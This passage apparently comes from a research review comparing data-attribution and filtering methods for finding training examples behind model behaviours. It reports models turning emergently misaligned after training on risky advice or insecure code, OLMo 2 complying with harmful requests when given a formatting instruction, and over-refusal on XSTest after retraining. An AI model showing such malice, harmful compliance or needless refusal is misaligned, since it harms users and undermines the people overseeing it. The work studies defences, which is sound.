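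Even an AUC of 0.865 would produce a poor reading list if culprits were rare. Suppose the scores of guilty and innocent examples both follow normal distributions with the same spread. The distance between their averages, in standard deviations, is then

*d* = √2 Φ⁻¹(AUC)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. An AUC of 0.865 gives *d* = 1.56. A cut-off that flags 1% of innocent examples lies 2.33 standard deviations above their average, so the share of guilty examples above it is

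1 − Φ(2.33 − 1.56) ≈ 22%

The table applies this to the 41,797 conversations in Pan and colleagues' first experiment, of which 97 (0.23%) were unsafe. The cut-off flags 417 safe conversations in every row.

| AUC | Unsafe conversations flagged | Share of flagged conversations that are unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| 0.604 | 2 | 0.6% |
| 0.865 | 22 | 5% |
| 0.99 | 81 | 16% |

At a cut-off of 0.865, a developer would read about 20 flagged conversations for each unsafe one and still miss three-quarters of the unsafe ones. In the balanced set of secure and insecure code, 96% of the examples flagged at the same cut-off would be insecure.

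Filtering can work with less precision than reading the examples, provided that the dataset can spare the safe examples removed along with the unsafe ones. Under the same assumptions, filtering out the top 20% of the 41,797 conversations would remove about 74 of the 97 unsafe ones and nearly 8,300 safe ones. This may be why a score too weak to identify the individual examples responsible for a behaviour can still improve a large dataset such as Tulu 3.

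### Filtering that did no better than chance

Rosser and Lee studied seven ordinary habits of a chat assistant, including using bold text, presenting both sides of an argument, telling users that their feelings are valid and refusing harmful requests. They started with the version of OLMo 3 7B produced by mid-training, a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning that focuses on maths, code, instructions and reasoning. They then fine-tuned it with LoRA on about 25,000 examples, a 1% sample of the data for the finished model.

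For each habit, they ranked the examples in several ways, including EK-FAC and a probe, which is a simple classifier trained on the model's activations to recognise the habit. They also compared how fine-tuning had shifted the model's activations on each example with how it had shifted them on prompts that bring out the habit, and asked Gemini 3 Flash to judge each example. They then removed the top-ranked 10% or 25% of examples, retrained the model and scored its answers to 100 questions per habit.

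None of the methods beat random removal on most habits. Only about 0.2% of the documents contained wording like "your feelings are valid", yet removing 10% of the documents did not make the model use it less often. Filtering with the probe seemed to reduce one habit, references to ethical frameworks, but the resulting model also resembled the mid-trained model on every other habit, so the fine-tuning had probably gone badly.

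Rosser and Lee also tested their methods on a case with a known cause. They trained a model on a mix of 6,000 examples of risky financial advice and 6,000 harmless conversations, and it became emergently misaligned. They then used each method to remove 6,000 examples from the mix.

| Method | Risky examples removed | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| No removal | 0 | 18.7% |
| Random | 3,019 | 13.9% |
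| EK-FAC | 4,249 | 12.2% |
| Activation shift | 4,058 | 6.1% |
| Probe | 4,583 | 2.7% |
| Language model judge | 5,837 | 0.0% |

EK-FAC removed far more of the risky examples than random removal would, but the resulting model was hardly better than the one trained after random removal. With 800 answers per model, the 1.8-point gap between them could easily be due to chance. The activation method removed slightly fewer risky examples than EK-FAC but halved the rate of misaligned answers. Rosser and Lee give a single rate for each method, so some of this difference could come from variation between training runs.

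EK-FAC barely passed this check, so its failure on the seven habits is weak evidence about the habits themselves. The judge and the probe worked well on the known cause but still failed on most of the habits, which suggests that the habits were hard to filter out.

The experiment with bold text supports this explanation. Rosser and Lee deleted every bold marker from the training data, so no ranking could have removed more, but the share of answers with bold text did not fall. A model they trained only on coding problems still learned most of the habits, though it used less bold text and validated feelings less often.

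Refusal was the exception. It did not increase after training on coding problems, and filtering with the judge or the probe reduced it. When Rosser and Lee added the highest-scoring quarter of the documents to the coding data, refusal returned. These results are good evidence that the high-scoring documents caused the refusal.

### Deleting examples or rewriting them

Luo and colleagues studied abstention, which means declining to answer a question that has no reliable answer. They used EK-FAC to score 64,000 examples from Tulu 3, then selected the top 1,600, which should have made abstention more likely ("helpful"), and the bottom 1,600, which should have made it less likely ("harmful"). They then retrained four models after deleting the selected examples, doubling their weight or replacing their responses.

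Deleting or doubling the selected examples had weak, inconsistent effects, some opposite to what the scores predicted. Selecting 800 or 3,200 examples instead did not help. The scores directly failed the filtering test, because they are supposed to estimate the effect of exactly these changes in the examples' weight.

Replacing the responses had much larger effects. Luo and colleagues kept each instruction but swapped its response for a stock refusal, such as a statement that the model could not verify the question's premises. The table shows the percentage of unanswerable questions on which each model then abstained.

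| Model | Original data | Random examples rewritten | Helpful examples rewritten | Harmful examples rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B | 35.4 | 38.5 | 43.0 | 49.0 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 47.5 | 47.6 | 56.1 | 63.2 |
| Gemma3-4B | 42.0 | 47.5 | 62.8 | 49.3 |
| OLMo2-7B | 46.9 | 50.2 | 59.7 | 63.3 |

EK-FAC was therefore better than random selection at finding instructions to pair with refusals. Many of the selected instructions were unanswerable questions, so a refusal would be a natural response. But this does not show that the original responses had taught the model when to abstain. The scores were more useful for finding where to add new training material than for finding the causes of existing behaviour.

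The results are also less favourable to plain gradient similarity. On OLMo2-1B, Luo and colleagues compared EK-FAC with several other ways of selecting examples to rewrite, including gradient dot product, cosine similarity and TRAK. EK-FAC had the strongest lasting effect, while most of the alternatives stayed much closer to random selection. The curvature correction seems to have mattered for rewriting, even though it made no difference to the success of deletion.

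Rankings from OLMo2-1B also worked for rewriting on the other three models. OLMo2-1B and OLMo2-7B shared 41.5% of their top 1,600 examples. Small models may therefore be better stand-ins for this purpose than the experiments on tracing individual answers suggest.

Luo and colleagues repeated the test with safety refusals on OLMo2-7B. On one set of harmful requests, the original model scored 79.2%, where higher is safer. It scored 78.4% after they deleted either end of the ranking and 76.3% after they deleted random examples. Rewriting the helpful examples as refusals raised the score to 88.0%, while rewriting random examples gave 79.5%. But rewriting the helpful examples also made the model refuse too much. Its score on XSTest, which includes safe requests that sound dangerous, fell from 51.6% to 25.2%.

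### Cheaper signals than gradients

Activations take less computation than gradients because they need no backward pass. Xiao and Aranguri used them to trace a behaviour that appeared in OLMo 2 7B during preference training, in which each example has an accepted and a rejected response and the model learns to favour the accepted one. After this training, the model still refused harmful requests on their own, but it sometimes complied when a request came with a harmless formatting instruction such as "no more than 50 words".

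Xiao and Aranguri collected 150 prompts that triggered this behaviour. For each one, they fed a harmful and a harmless response through the model from before preference training and recorded its average activations in one layer. The difference between the two, averaged over the prompts, gave a direction *b*. They represented each training example in the same way:

score(*z*) = cos(*b*, activations for the accepted response − activations for the rejected response)

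A high score means the example favours one response over another in much the same way as the harmful behaviour does. The table shows the percentage of harmful responses after removing the highest-scoring examples and repeating the preference training. Without filtering, 7.6% of responses were harmful.

| Method | 3,000 removed | 12,000 removed | 30,000 removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 6.8 | 8.2 | 6.7 |
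| LESS | 3.8 | 3.1 | 5.8 |
| Activations | 5.1 | 3.3 | 2.9 |
| Language model judge | 3.5 | 3.9 | 3.6 |

The activation method's best result was a 63% reduction, compared with 59% for LESS and 54% for the judge. The three random removals differ by up to 1.5 points, so half-point gaps between methods mean little. LESS reached a low rate with fewer removals but then got worse, possibly because it began to remove useful examples, as SimpleLoRIF may have done on Tulu 3.

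In many of the top-ranked examples, the accepted response was harmful and the rejected one was a refusal. Swapping the two responses in the top 30,000 examples lowered the rate to 1.7%, a 78% reduction. Swapping them in 30,000 random examples lowered it to 5.0%, so part of the improvement did not depend on the ranking. Both swaps reduced accuracy on a maths test by about 4 points, while filtering did not cause a similar drop.

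Ranking the whole dataset cost about $30 with activations, $320 with LESS and $500 with the judge. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, a company account of the same work, puts the cost of using activations at one-tenth as much "once trained". That figure leaves out the cost of finding the 150 prompts. To find them, Xiao and Aranguri generated 100 responses to each of 8,000 prompts, with and without a formatting instruction, from two versions of the model. This gave a judge about 3.2 million responses to score, over four times as many as the training data contains. LESS used the same 150 prompts, so activations were still cheaper than LESS, but ranking with the judge did not require them.

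Aranguri works at Goodfire, which sells interpretability tools and so has a commercial interest in this result. Goodfire has since applied a related method to Olmo 3. Ai2 (2026), which develops Olmo, reports that Goodfire traced part of a rise in harmful compliance to individual preference examples. Ai2 also has an interest, since its article presents the work as a benefit of its open training data. The article gives no figure for any reduction in harmful compliance from editing that data.

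The method in *Concept Influence* keeps gradients but changes the target. Kowal and colleagues, at the research organisation FAR.AI, first find a direction *v* in the model's activations that represents a trait such as malice. They then replace the gradient of an answer's loss with the gradient of the activation along *v*:

score(*z*) = g(*v*) · *H*⁻¹ g(*z*)

This should reduce the influence of words that happen to appear in the answer. For a question about violent revenge, ordinary influence functions pointed to training data about tax and cooking, while the new target pointed to data about oppression and crime.

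They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on four datasets that cause emergent misalignment. The new scores consistently separated harmful from harmless examples better than ordinary influence functions. Training on the full insecure-code dataset produced a malice score of about 1%, while training on a subset chosen for its high influence produced about 10%. This shows that a selected part of the data can have a stronger effect than the whole, but it doesn't show that removing that part eliminates the misalignment.

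Kowal and colleagues also tested two shortcuts that use only activations and run over 20 times faster. The simpler one gave the best result on the OpenAssistant conversations, where training on all the data had raised harmful answers by only about two points. The shortcuts do worse when the fine-tuning data differs greatly from the situations the developer tests. Gradients may therefore be worth the extra computation when the training examples that cause a behaviour look unlike it. In the abstract, Kowal and colleagues claim only "comparable performance to classical influence functions", which is more modest than the conclusion on their website.

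Another method, AirRep (Sun and colleagues, 2025), trains a separate model to represent examples for attribution. None of these filtering experiments included AirRep, so they don't show how it compares with gradients or activations.

Judges did better than gradients on the planted financial advice and about as well on OLMo 2's preference data. They work well when bad examples look bad to a reader. On Tulu 3, where few examples look unsafe, the judge soon had no examples left to flag, and gradients became more useful.

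### Why the results conflict

Filtering can fail even with a perfect ranking if too many examples teach the behaviour. Suppose a share *s* of the data teaches it and the developer removes a share *f*, all of it from those examples. If *f* is smaller than *s*, the share that remains is

(*s* − *f*) / (1 − *f*)

Removing a small share of the training examples can eliminate all those that encourage a rare behaviour, but only some of those that encourage a common one. For instance, if 0.23% of the examples encourage a harmful answer, removing 1% of the data can eliminate them all. If 40% encourage bold text, removing even the best-chosen 10% means that 33% of the remaining examples still encourage it. Repetition also made individual documents harder to find in the fact-tracing experiments, but here too many examples would remain even if every document were easy to find.

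However, repetition cannot fully explain Rosser and Lee's results. Deleting every bold marker should have worked no matter how often bold text appeared. The coding problems also contained few conversations about feelings or politics, yet training on them brought out most of the habits.

Rosser and Lee think the model more likely learned these habits before fine-tuning. Mid-training included Tulu 3, which the developers of OLMo 3 also used to build part of the fine-tuning data. When Rosser and Lee started the mid-trained model's reasoning with "Okay", many of its habits moved closer to the fine-tuned model's. Fine-tuning may therefore have taught the model to act as an assistant more consistently, which brought out the other habits.

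They tested this by starting from a model that had not been through mid-training, and filtering worked somewhat better on the two habits they tried, especially validating feelings. This supports their explanation, but the models that scored lower on these habits were often worse assistants in general. Before computing any scores, a developer can make a similar check by prompting the model from before fine-tuning to act as an assistant and seeing whether it already shows the behaviour.

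Nobody planted the preference examples that made OLMo 2 comply with harmful requests, yet filtering them out worked, so the difference between planted and natural causes explains less than it might seem to. Like planted examples, these directly demonstrated the behaviour and made up a small part of the data. Refusal in OLMo 3 also seems to have depended on examples that demonstrated it. Most of the successful tests concern whether a model refuses or complies, so they are weak evidence about whether filtering would change other behaviours, such as political bias or flattery.

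The apparent conflict between the two studies of Tulu 3 may be due to how much data each removed. Luo and colleagues deleted 2.5% of their sample and saw no reliable effect on safety. Reddy and colleagues saw a clear effect when they removed 20%, but when they removed 5%, the attack success rate fell by only 3 points, which is within the error. The results are compatible if many examples in Tulu 3 each weaken safety a little. In OLMo 2's preference data, by contrast, removing the 0.8% of examples that LESS ranked highest halved the harmful behaviour, which suggests that the cause was concentrated in a much smaller share of the examples.

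The two studies of Tulu 3 also used different targets. Luo and colleagues looked for examples that affected the probability of a refusal, while Reddy and colleagues looked for examples similar to unsafe responses. An example can make a model's refusals less fluent without making the model more likely to help with a crime.

It is unclear what an ideal target would contain. The method of He and colleagues subtracts the gradients of safe responses from those of unsafe responses to the same prompts, which should cancel their shared topic and format. But when Reddy and colleagues applied that method to Tulu 3, the attack success rate for Qwen was 46.3%, compared with 37.0% for SafeTulu. The two methods also group the targets differently, so the subtraction may not be the cause. If it is the cause, some of SafeTulu's benefit came from removing examples that resemble both safe and unsafe responses.
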